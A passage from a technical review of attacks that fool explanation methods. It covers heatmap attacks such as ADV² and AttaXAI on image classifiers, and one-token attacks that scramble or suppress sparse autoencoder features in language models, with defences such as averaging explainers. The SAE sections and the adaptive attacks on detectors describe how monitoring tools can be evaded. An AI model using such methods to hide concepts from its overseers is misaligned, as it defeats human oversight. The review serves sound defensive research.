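where $a_k$ is the $k$-th activation map and $w_{k,c}$ its weight. The activations respond to the image even inside a single linear region, so the attacker gets a usable signal from the start. GradCAM takes its weights from gradients, which don't change within a region, but it multiplies them by the same kind of activations. Zhang and colleagues reached a 100% success rate against it too.

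Smoothing can also help the defender. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that explanations became more robust when the model itself used softplus instead of ReLU and a smooth version of max pooling, another operation with corners. The attacker smooths only a private copy, so the hospital's map still jumps at the corners in the original model. If the hospital's own model has no corners, its map can change only gradually, so a small change to the image moves it less.

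*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) added a training method called ATEX to a baseline softplus network. It tested two attacks, one meant to draw attention to a random square of 5 × 5 pixels and the other to suppress the 50 most important pixels. Explanation maps from the ATEX models stayed more stable than those from softplus alone, and the advantage grew as the attacks became stronger. ATEX reduced accuracy slightly on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and negligibly on MNIST (handwritten digits), but images in both sets are far less detailed than chest X-rays.

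### Results for four explainers

Zhang and colleagues tested ADV² on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, two state-of-the-art classifiers in 2018. They tested each on 1,000 photographs drawn at random from those it had labelled correctly in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The attack had to make the classifier predict a randomly chosen wrong class while keeping the explainer's map for the unaltered photograph. Noppel and Wressnegger call this kind of attack explanation-preserving. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran projected gradient descent, which attacks only the prediction and always succeeded.

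| Explainer | Wrong class reached (ResNet / DenseNet) | Map distance, prediction-only attack (ResNet) | Map distance, ADV² (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 100% / 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100% / 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 98% / 96% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% / 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The success rates in the second column cover only the model's predictions. Adding the map as a second goal barely reduced these rates, and the model gave the wrong class an average probability of at least 0.98. The last two columns measure success against the explainer by the average difference per pixel between the maps before and after the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. ADV² reduced this difference by at least 60% in every row, and for RTS the maps became nearly identical.

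Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the highlighted areas overlap. They divided the area that both maps highlight by the area that at least one highlights, and counted a map as plausible if the result exceeded 0.5. The average was above 0.5 for all four explainers and above 0.9 for RTS. However, the threshold comes from object detection, where researchers use it to judge whether a program has drawn a box in roughly the right place. Meeting it doesn't establish that a doctor would accept a heatmap that shares half its area with the right one. The claim that people couldn't tell the maps apart rests on sample images.

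Another test used photographs of skin lesions and a competition-winning classifier that sorts them into seven diseases. The overlap exceeded 0.62 for every explainer. This test is closer to the hospital example, although the overseer is again a formula.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the attacker could choose any map. They paired random wrong classes with random target maps, such as a rectangle or circle placed anywhere on the image, and ADV² still reached the wrong class in 99% to 100% of cases on ResNet. The CAM maps were at a distance of 0.04 from the target and 0.50 from the original. The gradient maps matched their targets less closely, at 0.10 from the target and 0.16 from the original. For three of the four explainers, the attacker could set the predicted class and the heatmap almost independently. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a gap between the model and its explainer,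 since each explainer captures only one aspect of what the model does. Consistent with this, an image prepared against one explainer rarely produced a plausible map in another.

The poorer results for gradient maps have a plausible cause. An attack on the prediction exploits the model's gradients, and a gradient map displays them, so it is hard to do the first without disturbing the second. Zhang and colleagues made this argument precise for integrated gradients, a related explainer whose relevance scores add up to the difference between the model's output for an image and its output for a baseline image. If the baseline is the original image $x_\circ$ and the altered image is $x_*$, the scores $\Delta m_i$ satisfy

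$$f(x_*) - f(x_\circ) = \sum_i \Delta m_i \le \sum_i |\Delta m_i|$$

To raise the probability of pneumonia by 0.9, the attacker must therefore accept relevance scores with a total size of at least 0.9. Zhang and colleagues use this total as a stand-in for the visible difference between the two maps. They admit that this constrains the attacker only weakly. A total of 0.9 spread evenly over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image is about 0.00002 per pixel, which no doctor could see.

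### What later tests added

A defence that looks strong against an attacker who knows only the model and the explainer can be weak against one who also knows the defence. Feature squeezing, for example, simplifies an image, such as by blurring it slightly, and flags the image if the prediction changes. One kind of blurring caught 98.6% of the ADV² images aimed at MASK and 99.0% of those aimed at RTS. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker knowledge of the detector and included it in the attack's objective, these rates fell to 16.5% and 3.4%, while the maps stayed about as close to the originals as before. Another kind of blurring still caught 51.7% of the MASK images.

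Earlier work, including ADV², had found that under certain conditions, fooling the classifier and the explainer together was not much harder than fooling the classifier alone. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) revisited this result and concluded that hiding from the explainer "could be challenging". It proposed measuring the change in the maps for two classes at once. At the hospital, this might mean checking the heatmap for "healthy" as well as the one for "pneumonia". An attack tuned to keep one map unchanged may still change the other. The paper also proved that training a model to keep this two-class change small makes its predictions harder to attack.

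The high success rates of ADV² therefore apply to an overseer who looks at one map from one explainer. They are good evidence that a single heatmap offers little protection against an attacker with full knowledge of the system, but weaker evidence about a hospital that compares several maps. An attacker who knew about the comparison could still try to include it in the objective, as Zhang and colleagues did with the detector.

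### Changing one token to change the concepts

Attacks on sparse autoencoders work on text, where an attacker cannot use the tiny, invisible changes that make image attacks possible. A language model's input consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an attacker has to replace a whole token with another. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025), the attacker could change or add exactly one token.

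The experiments covered two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and one of Meta's Llama 3, with publicly available SAEs. The texts came from four collections: requests to a chatbot, news headlines, film reviews, and sentences about art or science. Each combination of model, SAE and collection had 200 pairs of unrelated texts, such as a business headline and a sports headline. The attacker needed the language model's gradients and the weights of the SAE's encoder, the half that turns activations into features. Scrambling the list of features did not require their labels, but an attacker who wants to hide a particular concept has to know which feature represents it.

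The main measure compares the $k$ most active features before and after the change:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|\mathcal{I}_k(z) \cap \mathcal{I}_k(z')|}{k}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the feature values for the original and the altered text, and $\mathcal{I}_k$ selects the $k$ largest. Changing one token reduced the list's overlap with the original to roughly 20–30% when the attacker only wanted to make the list different. When the attacker wanted the list to resemble that of the unrelated text, the overlap with that text's list nearly doubled. These figures are averages over attacks at every position in the text, so an attacker who could choose the best position would do better.

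Li and colleagues also targeted individual features, five per text. Their attack switched off about 90% of the features they targeted for deactivation, including well-understood ones such as a feature that responds to words like "hurled", "fled" and "fell". The attack consistently failed only when it tried to switch on the features with the lowest values for a text without reference to a second text. Li and colleagues think many of these are dead features, which no input can activate. An attacker can therefore remove a concept from the overseer's list much more reliably than add an arbitrary one.

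If the language model itself represented the altered text differently, a changed list of features would not be an error in the SAE. To check this, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations directly, to recognise one property of each collection, such as whether a headline is about business. They applied each probe to 600 altered texts. The share of texts in which the probe missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in four of the twelve tests it did not rise at all. So the activations still contained the information, even though the SAE's list of features had largely changed.

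This does not make the probes a safe replacement. The attacker targeted only the SAE, and someone with full knowledge could target both. Each probe also tested only one broad property, and some of the edits did change the meaning. One changed the headline "Federated sales decline in August" to "Federated defenses decline in August", which is still about business but no longer about sales. Another replaced "Depot" in "Office Depot" with the name of a programming component, and the overlap fell to 23.8%. An SAE should register some of these changes in meaning, and an overseer who reads the text as well as the features would notice something wrong.

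### How much changes without an attacker

As a control for ordinary variation, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. Between 66% and 73% of the top features remained, depending on the model and SAE, so about 30% of the overlap disappeared without any attack.

| | One synonym | One token chosen by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the original features | 66–73% | Roughly 20–30% |
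| Selected features switched off | 0% | About 90% |

The attacker therefore accounts for roughly 40 to 50 percentage points of the lost overlap, which is less than the headline figure. The contrast with synonyms is much sharper for individual features, because synonyms never switched off a selected feature. But synonyms preserve the meaning, while many of the attacker's tokens are nonsense in context. A comparison with random nonsense tokens would show how much of the damage requires any knowledge of the weights.

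Two studies from 2026 test the stability of the features, also without an attacker. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features for each token and set the rest to zero. It measures how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. In GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, common features nearly always stayed active. For rare features, the rate fell from 0.650 in a small SAE to 0.585 in a larger one. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 reduced it by 14.8 points on average, although the SAE rebuilt the activations more accurately.

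This happens because a feature that only just makes the top $k$ can lose its place when a competitor's score rises slightly. Among the active features nearest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out under a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. This fits the synonym control, in which Li and colleagues chose to switch off the most active features, which were well clear of any cutoff. It also suggests that an attacker with full knowledge of an SAE can use the encoder's weights to calculate how far each feature is from the cutoff and see which ones will be easy to remove, though Huang and colleagues did not test whether attackers benefit from this. A change to the training procedure raised the survival of rare features by 8.83 points, but this was also tested against ordinary paraphrases.

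In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) built 200 sequences by adding up to five adjectives to a noun, then counted how many of the noun's original features disappeared. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so its feature list should contain the features for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". The lists changed far more than the meaning did. Some loss is unavoidable in a TopK SAE, because the number of active features is fixed and each new feature has to displace an old one.

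An overseer who sees the list of features change therefore can't conclude that someone has tampered with the text. This makes tampering somewhat easier to hide, since the effects of a small manipulation may look like the usual noise. A monitor that raised an alarm at every large change would be raising alarms constantly.

Two other 2026 papers on attacks and SAEs measure the model's outputs, so neither shows whether an overseer could rely on the list of features. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) found that language models produced fewer harmful answers under attack when SAEs were inserted into them. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed that inserting a tampered SAE can change what a model writes.

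An attacker has full knowledge of an SAE only if they have its trained weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, two SAEs with the same design and training data often share fewer than 50% of their features if they start from different random numbers. An attacker who knows everything about how the hospital trained its SAE, but doesn't have the weights, may therefore see a substantially different list of concepts from the overseer's.

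## Grey-box attackers: the model is known and the explainer is not, or the reverse

Suppose the hospital uses a classifier that anyone can download but does not disclose which program draws its heatmaps. An insider can still make the classifier return "pneumonia", because the prediction depends only on the model. The heatmap is harder to control, because the insider has to prepare the X-ray against an explainer of their own choosing and hope the result transfers to the one the hospital uses.

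### Preparing an image for the wrong explainer

Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of transfer on ResNet-50. They used ADV² to make images that the model misclassified while one explainer's map stayed close to its original, and then ran the other three explainers on the same images. The table shows the average difference per pixel between each map and its original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower numbers are better for the attacker. In the last row, the attacker targeted only the prediction.

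| Image prepared against | GRAD map | CAM map | MASK map | RTS map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.04 (direct) | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| CAM | 0.09 | 0.05 (direct) | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| MASK | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.09 (direct) | 0.74 |
| RTS | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.01 (direct) |
| No explainer | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Five of the twelve transferred attacks moved the map further than the attack that ignored the explainer, and one moved it equally far. The worst case for the attacker was an image prepared against MASK but read with RTS, where the map moved by 0.74, compared with 0.22 for the attack that ignored the explainer.

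Images prepared against CAM did better, moving the MASK map by 0.18 rather than 0.28 and the RTS map by 0.13 rather than 0.22. This is roughly half the improvement that a direct attack achieves. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer between explainers "seems low", which fits most of the table and would be expected if each explainer captures only one aspect of the model. But an attacker who guesses the wrong explainer can still get some of the benefit of a direct attack.

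Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, studied an attacker who instead keeps the prediction and tries to replace the map with that of another image. The experiment used 100 ImageNet photographs and VGG16, an image classifier from 2014. The attacker knew all of VGG16's weights and altered the images to manipulate the maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Rieger and Hansen then applied Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) to the altered images. LRP starts from the model's score and divides it among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

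Any two maps from the same explainer resemble each other to some degree, so Rieger and Hansen counted only the similarity that the attack added:

$$s = m(E_{\text{target}}, E_{\text{altered}}) - m(E_{\text{target}}, E_{\text{original}})$$

Here $m$ is a measure of similarity, such as the correlation between two maps or the overlap between their top 10% of pixels, and each $E$ is a map. An attack with no effect scores 0. For most of the 100 images, $s$ was clearly higher for Guided Backpropagation than for LRP. Rieger and Hansen plot this result with one dot per image, which shows the direction of the difference better than its size.

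The result is more surprising than the one for ADV², because the two explainers are related. Zhang and colleagues had described gradient maps, SmoothGrad and LRP as fundamentally equivalent, and expected their attack on GRAD to extend to the whole family. An attacker can use the same method against each of them, but Rieger and Hansen's test suggests that the attacker has to prepare a new image for each explainer.

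### Why hiding a feature gives a different answer

The two-input model from the white-box attack, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01 \sin(300\,x_2)$, shows how one explainer can resist an attack that defeats another. With the lung patch $x_1$ fixed at 1, raising the letter input $x_2$ from $\pi/600$ to $\pi/300$ changed the gradient map from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$.

Now suppose the hospital uses an explainer that sets each input to zero in turn and records how much the score changes. After the attack the score is 1.00. Hiding the lung patch reduces it to 0, and hiding the letter leaves it at 1.00, so the map is $(1, 0)$. Before the attack the map was $(1, 0.01)$. The lung patch ranks first in both maps, and the attack has even reduced the letter's value to 0.

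The gradient map responds to the steepness of the ripple, which is 3. The hiding map responds to the ripple's height, which is 0.01, so it gives the letter at most 0.01 whatever the value of $x_2$. The attacker succeeded against the gradient map by finding a place where the score changes steeply but only by a small amount, and hiding a feature is insensitive to such places. Rieger and Hansen suspect that attacks on real networks similarly exploit spots where the gradient varies sharply.

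Explainers that hide features are not safe in general. ADV² attacks aimed directly at MASK, which also hides parts of the image, fooled it nearly every time. MASK's weakness lies in how the model responds to damaged images, and an attacker has to exploit that weakness separately.

### Averaging several explainers

If explainers have different weaknesses, a hospital could combine them. Rieger and Hansen propose scaling each map so that its values add up to 1 and then averaging the maps pixel by pixel. In the example, the gradient map after the attack becomes $(0.25, 0.75)$ and the hiding map is $(1, 0)$, so the average is

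$$\frac{(0.25, 0.75) + (1, 0)}{2} = (0.625, 0.375)$$

The lung patch ranks first again. A steeper ripple would not change this, because even if the letter got all of the gradient map's relevance, it would still have less than half of the average. But the letter's share has risen from almost zero before the attack to more than a third. A doctor would still see colour on the letter, and may start to doubt a correct diagnosis.

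The result depends on which explainers go into the average. Three gradient-like explainers with the same weakness and one hiding explainer give

$$\frac{3\,(0.25, 0.75) + (1, 0)}{4} = (0.4375, 0.5625)$$

and the attack succeeds. With these numbers, the letter comes first whenever more than two thirds of the explainers are gradient-like. A hospital that adds more explainers of the same kind can therefore make its average easier to fool.

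Rieger and Hansen support averaging with a formula from statistics. Suppose that a true map $\hat{E}$ exists and that the error of a map is its squared distance from $\hat{E}$. For $J$ explainers with maps $E_j$ and average $\bar{E}$,

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j - \hat{E} \rVert^2}_{\text{typical error}} = \underbrace{\lVert \bar{E} - \hat{E} \rVert^2}_{\text{error of the average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j - \bar{E} \rVert^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

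Disagreement is never negative, so the average is never worse than the typical explainer. If $(1, 0)$ is the true map in the example, averaging the two explainers halves the typical error, from 0.5625 to 0.28125. With three gradient-like explainers and one hiding explainer, averaging removes only a quarter of the typical error. If all the explainers make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so averaging removes none of the error. The formula compares the average with the typical explainer, not with the best one, which in this example is the hiding explainer, whose map has no error.

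In a second experiment, Rieger and Hansen attacked an average of three explainers: the plain gradient map, Guided Backpropagation and LRP. The attacker was white-box, since it knew which explainers were averaged and in what proportions. The experiment is relevant to grey-box attackers because it shows how much protection remains once an attacker knows the defender's choice of explainers. The last column of the table comes from another attack, which tried to remove all relevance from a square in the middle of the image.

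| Map under attack | Added correlation with the target | Added overlap of top 10% of pixels | Relevance left in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.74 | 0.40 | 6% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 2% |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 4% |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 14% |

Averaging reduced the added correlation by roughly 30% and the added overlap by 40% to 50%, but the average still came to resemble the attacker's target, with an added correlation of 0.54. The attack on the square also removed 86% of the original relevance. Rieger and Hansen claim in their abstract that the explanation remains robust even against an attacker with full knowledge, but these figures don't support so strong a claim.

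The attack on the average also changed the photographs less than the attacks on single explainers did. Rieger and Hansen take this as further evidence that averaging removes weaknesses. The attack could also have stopped before it had changed the images as much as it could, in which case a more persistent attacker would get better results than those in the table. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by allowing every attack the same amount of change.

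This average offered some protection, although the example suggests it should offer little because all three explainers trace the score back through the network. Even related explainers must therefore have partly different weaknesses. Rieger and Hansen think averaging smooths out abrupt changes, much as SmoothGrad does but with less computation. They left out GradCAM because they concentrated on explainers that earlier attacks had already fooled. Adding an explainer that hides parts of the input would have been a stronger test of the idea.

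A hospital may want to average its explainers even if nobody attacks it. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, tested how well explanation maps find the image segments that a prediction depends on. They removed the top-ranked segments and measured how far the prediction score fell. On five ImageNet classifiers, the averaged map did at least as well as each individual explainer tested, including LIME.

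### What later tests found

These experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and use older classifiers, but the setup is still in use. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) used VGG16 and 100 pairs of ImageNet images to compare a new explainer, SRD, with five established ones. After the attack, SRD's maps kept more of their original structure than the other explainers' maps at the same resolution. The attacker targeted each explainer directly, so the comparison shows which single explainer is hardest to fool when the attacker knows which one is in use. It does not test what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong explainer or when the maps of several explainers are averaged. It also covers only explainers whose maps an attacker can differentiate, which excludes many methods that hide parts of the image.

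Other recent results suggest that attacks transfer better than the early tests implied. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text, shifting the heatmap without changing the prediction. It then tested the altered images on three other explainers: one based on activations, one on gradients, and RISE, which covers random parts of the image. The maps shifted for every explainer and every dataset. As a control, the researchers removed the explanation term from the attack, leaving only the terms that hold the prediction steady. The heatmap then changed very little, so small changes to the image do not alone explain the shift.

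However, *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* also reports that these three explainers produce diffuse, poor-quality maps for CLIP even without an attack, so shifts in these maps are weaker evidence than shifts in reliable maps would be.

In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) replaced words with synonyms so that the predicted class stayed the same but the ranking of important words changed. They tested six kinds of classifier and three explainers: a gradient map, integrated gradients, and attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each word. They then tried the altered texts on other models and explainers. With about 10% of the words replaced, some transferred attacks reduced the correlation with the original explanation by about 0.4 more than random synonyms did, but they were still much weaker than direct attacks.

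The attackers' goals explain much of the difference between these results and the earlier ones. ADV² had to keep a map the same, and Rieger and Hansen's attacker had to reproduce a particular map. Both goals require precision, which is easily lost when the explainer changes. Ivankay and colleagues' attacker only had to disturb the ranking, and almost any large change would do that. An insider who wants to hide a false diagnosis behind a normal-looking heatmap therefore depends heavily on guessing the right explainer, much more than someone who only wants doctors to distrust the heatmaps.

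### Knowing the explainer but not the model

A vendor may advertise that its product uses gradient heatmaps but keep the classifier's weights secret. The attacker then knows the explainer but has to use a surrogate model. Zhang and colleagues point out that many explainers are derived directly from the model, so an attacker who has trained a surrogate classifier can derive a surrogate explainer from it. They left this attack for later work.

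The difficulty is that two models can agree on every prediction and still have different gradient maps. Suppose the attacker's surrogate for the two-input model is

$$f'(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01 \cos(300\,x_2)$$

Its score never differs from the real one by more than 0.015, so the surrogate looks like an excellent copy. But its ripple has its steep places where the real ripple is flat:

| | Real model's gradient map | Surrogate's gradient map |
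|---|---|---|
| $x_2 = \pi/600$ | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| $x_2 = \pi/300$ | (1, 3) | (1, 0) |

An attacker who relied on this surrogate would expect the move from $\pi/600$ to $\pi/300$ to take the letter off the map, but it actually puts the letter there. The two models' hiding maps nearly agree, since both give the letter at most 0.02. A surrogate that copies predictions well should therefore be a better guide to an explainer that uses only predictions than to one that uses gradients. The example is deliberately extreme, and experiments would have to measure how often real surrogates mislead an attacker in this way.

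*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) tested whether an attack transfers between models that classify sequences of measurements, such as sensor signals. It trained two classifiers independently and paired one with an explainer called TimeX and the other with TimeX++, a later version. The attack tried to produce a wrong class together with a chosen explanation. Examples prepared on one pair worked better on the other than examples from ADV² or from an attack on the prediction alone. This held in both directions and for all five measures, which covered both the prediction and the explanation.

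So a surrogate can help even when the attacker wants a particular explanation. But beating weaker attacks is a modest standard, and the two explainers are closely related. The researchers stress that they have not shown a fully black-box attack. In the grid, their attacker has partial knowledge of both the model and the explainer.

Surrogates work less well for sparse autoencoders, because an attacker without the autoencoder's trained weights does not know its list of features. Li and colleagues used a one-token attack to alter texts for one language model, then gave the altered texts to another. The texts still moved the second model's feature list away from that of the original text and towards that of an unrelated text. It is unclear how much of the effect survived, because they describe the loss as notable in one place and marginal in another.

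The movement towards the unrelated text is the stronger evidence, because any nonsense word, or even a synonym, might change a list of features, but a random word would not be expected to move the list in a chosen direction.

Li and colleagues could not test the more worrying attack, which switches off one chosen feature, because feature numbers do not match across SAEs and the features of different models stand for different concepts. An attacker who wants to hide "lung infection" from the overseer's list would first have to find a feature with a similar meaning in the surrogate's SAE, then hope that the same word suppresses both. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects individual concepts better than it protects the list as a whole.

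Some attackers may not need a surrogate during the attack itself. Ivankay and colleagues collected the most common word replacements from their successful attacks into a fixed list, such as "cinematographic" for "movie" in film reviews. Applying the list to new texts reduced the correlation between the original and altered explanations without querying the model. They built the list by querying all of their own models and explainers, but they report that such lists also work on models that were not used to build them. An attacker could build a list on public models and use it against a private one.

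### Keeping the explainer secret or choosing it at random

Rieger and Hansen mention that a hospital could use low transfer by keeping its explainer secret or by choosing one at random for each image. In both cases the attacker may prepare the X-ray for the wrong explainer.

Keeping the explainer secret is the weaker of these defences. Few explainers are in common use, and an attacker who has the model can run all of them on their own computer. Comparing the results with a few leaked heatmaps may be enough to identify the explainer in use.

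The attacker can also avoid guessing by aiming at every likely explainer at once. In the ADV² objective this means one explanation loss for each of the $J$ explainers:

$$\min_x \; \ell_{\mathrm{prd}}(f(x), c_t) + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_j\, \ell_{\mathrm{int}}(g_j(x; f), m_j)$$

Zhang and colleagues warned that an attacker could adapt to several explainers in this way, but did not test it. The closest experiment is Rieger and Hansen's attack on an average of explainers, which suggests that the attacker would do worse than against one explainer but would still be far from failing. Reliably defeating a randomly chosen explainer requires every map to look right individually, whereas fooling an average requires only the combined map to look right, so errors in one explainer can cancel errors in another. Attackers who can change the model's weights have an easier task. Rieger and Hansen note that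 such an attack carried over to every explainer in an earlier study.

A defender can reply that each additional explainer is another constraint on the attacker, particularly if the explainers differ in kind. If the hospital picks one of four explainers at random and the attacker can fool only one, an altered X-ray passes with probability 1/4. An insider who needs five false diagnoses to go unnoticed succeeds with probability

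$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

or about 0.1%. But an attacker who needs only one success in ten attempts, and loses nothing when an attempt fails, succeeds with probability $1 - (3/4)^{10}$, or about 94%. Random choice therefore works best when the hospital investigates suspicious heatmaps. The calculation also assumes that a failed attack produces a map that a doctor would find suspicious. Zhang and colleagues' images prepared against CAM show that a failed attack may look only slightly wrong.

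Keeping the explainer secret also hinders the people who check and use the system. An outside auditor who does not know which explainer the hospital uses cannot reproduce a heatmap or test the method for weaknesses, and researchers cannot warn the hospital about a flaw in an explainer they don't know it uses. In the two-input model, the gradient map and the hiding map are both correct after the attack, but a doctor who didn't know which one was on the screen could not interpret it.

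The hospital can solve part of this problem by publishing its whole set of explainers and keeping only the random choice secret, as cryptographers publish an algorithm and keep only the key secret. Auditors could then test every explainer, and the hospital could label each heatmap with its method once the image is in the system and the attacker can no longer change it. The protection would also hold if attackers knew the list, whereas a hospital that relied only on hiding the name of its explainer would lose its protection as soon as the name leaked, possibly without noticing.

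Choosing an explainer at random still discards information that the hospital could use. A hospital with four explainers could run them all on every X-ray and compare the results. In the two-input model, a random choice between the gradient map and the hiding map would show the doctor the misleading map half the time. Averaging the two maps would keep the lung patch on top every time, and showing them side by side would let the doctor see that they disagree. Zhang and colleagues caution that explainers often disagree on ordinary images too, so the hospital would first have to learn how much disagreement is normal.

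## Black-box attackers: only queries and answers

An outsider with an upload account has neither the hospital's model weights nor a list of its explainers. They can only upload X-rays and study the responses, so the attack depends heavily on how much the service returns.

### Labels, scores and maps

A black-box attacker may get only a label, a score for each class, or the scores together with the heatmap. The heatmap contains 50,176 relevance values for a 224 × 224 image.

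The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01 \sin(300\,x_2)$ shows how much these cases differ. Suppose the lung patch $x_1$ is 1, the letter $x_2$ starts at $\pi/600$, and the attacker raises $x_2$ by 0.001.

| What the service returns | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Score, to three decimals | 1.010 | 1.010 |
| Gradient map | (1, 0) | (1, 0.89) |

The label and the score stay the same, but the map now highlights the letter almost as strongly as the lung patch. An attacker who wants the map to highlight the letter therefore knows that this modification helped.

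Scores also help an attacker who only wants a wrong prediction. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes attacks that use scores as generally stronger than attacks that use labels. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks on the predictions of image classifiers. They found that with 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that saw every score almost always succeeded. The far more successful label-only attack in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey may have had more queries or an easier goal.

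Many real services return scores for only the most likely classes, and these scores help an attacker only if the attacker has a method for exploiting them. Suya and colleagues found just one attack designed for this situation. When they adapted a strong score-based attack to use only the top score, a label-only attack that ignored the score mostly did better.

### How queries replace gradients

A white-box attacker uses the weights to calculate how a loss $L$, which measures how far the attack is from its goal, changes with each input value. A black-box attacker can measure the same thing by changing one value slightly and comparing the answers:

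$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h\,e_i) - L(x)}{h}$$

Here $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th value. A 224 × 224 colour image has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total. The attacker needs one query per value and one for the unaltered image, so each step requires 150,529 queries, and an attack takes many steps.

It is cheaper to change all the values at once by random amounts. With $n$ random directions $u_k$, drawn from a normal distribution, the estimate is

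$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + \sigma u_k) - L(x)}{\sigma}\, u_k$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. Directions that increase the loss count positively, and directions that reduce it count negatively. On average $\hat{g}$ matches the gradient if the loss is roughly linear nearby, but the typical error is $\sqrt{(d+1)/n}$ times the length of the gradient for an input with $d$ values. With 100 directions and 150,528 values, the error is about 39 times as long as the gradient itself. The attacker can still make progress, because the errors of many small steps partly cancel while the useful parts add up. Some attackers don't estimate a gradient at all. They make a random change, keep it if the loss improves, and try again.

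An attacker who samples randomly also doesn't need the smoothed copy of a ReLU network that a white-box attack on its gradient map requires. If the random changes are large enough to reach neighbouring linear regions, the attacker can see how the map differs there.

All of this works only if the attacker can calculate the loss from the service's answers. If the loss includes the heatmap, the attacker needs the heatmap for every altered image. An attacker who sees only scores would need 150,529 queries to reconstruct one gradient map by finite differences, and would first have to know that the hospital uses gradient maps.

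### AttaXAI: copying another image's map

Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, assumed that the service returns both the scores and the explanation map for each query. Their attack, AttaXAI, keeps the prediction and tries to replace the map with that of an unrelated image, so it is prediction-preserving and targeted. The loss has two parts:

$$L = \alpha\, \lVert g(\tilde{x}) - g(x_{\text{target}}) \rVert + \beta\, \lVert f(\tilde{x}) - f(x) \rVert$$

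The first part measures how far the altered image's map is from the target map, and the second measures how far the altered image's scores are from the original image's scores. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two. AttaXAI reduces this loss by random sampling. The attacker gets the target map by submitting the target image.

Tamam and colleagues tested VGG16 and MobileNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of very small images, and VGG16 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet. They attacked five explainers: the gradient map, the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, Guided Backpropagation, LRP, and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with a reference value. For each combination of model, dataset and explainer, they used 100 random pairs of images and allowed up to 50,000 queries per attack. That is a third of the queries finite differences would need for one step on a 224 × 224 image.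 In many runs, the map stopped getting closer to its target after about 25,000 queries.

The predicted class never changed, and in the printed examples the altered image's map looks like the target. The results are average losses, not success rates, so it's harder to judge how well the attack works in general. Between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, the map loss fell by 25% to 34%, depending on the model and dataset. Over the same range, the measured change to the image more than tripled in three of the four combinations, from 0.010 to about 0.034. (The final figure for Inception-v3 is about 80,000 times smaller than the one before it, which looks like a misprint.) Tamam and colleagues want the altered image to stay close to the original, but nothing in their loss enforces this, so some of the later improvement may come from changing the image more.

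Whether the map losses are small depends on the scale of the maps. The loss for VGG16 on ImageNet is 0.00000000079. As a mean squared error, this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.00003 per pixel. If the values in a 224 × 224 map add up to 1, the average pixel has a relevance of about 0.00002, which is less than the typical error. A map with such errors could still resemble its target if most of the relevance sits in a few bright areas, but the loss alone doesn't establish that it does. Tamam and colleagues observed that a smaller distance did not always make an attack more convincing, and they call for a better measure of success.

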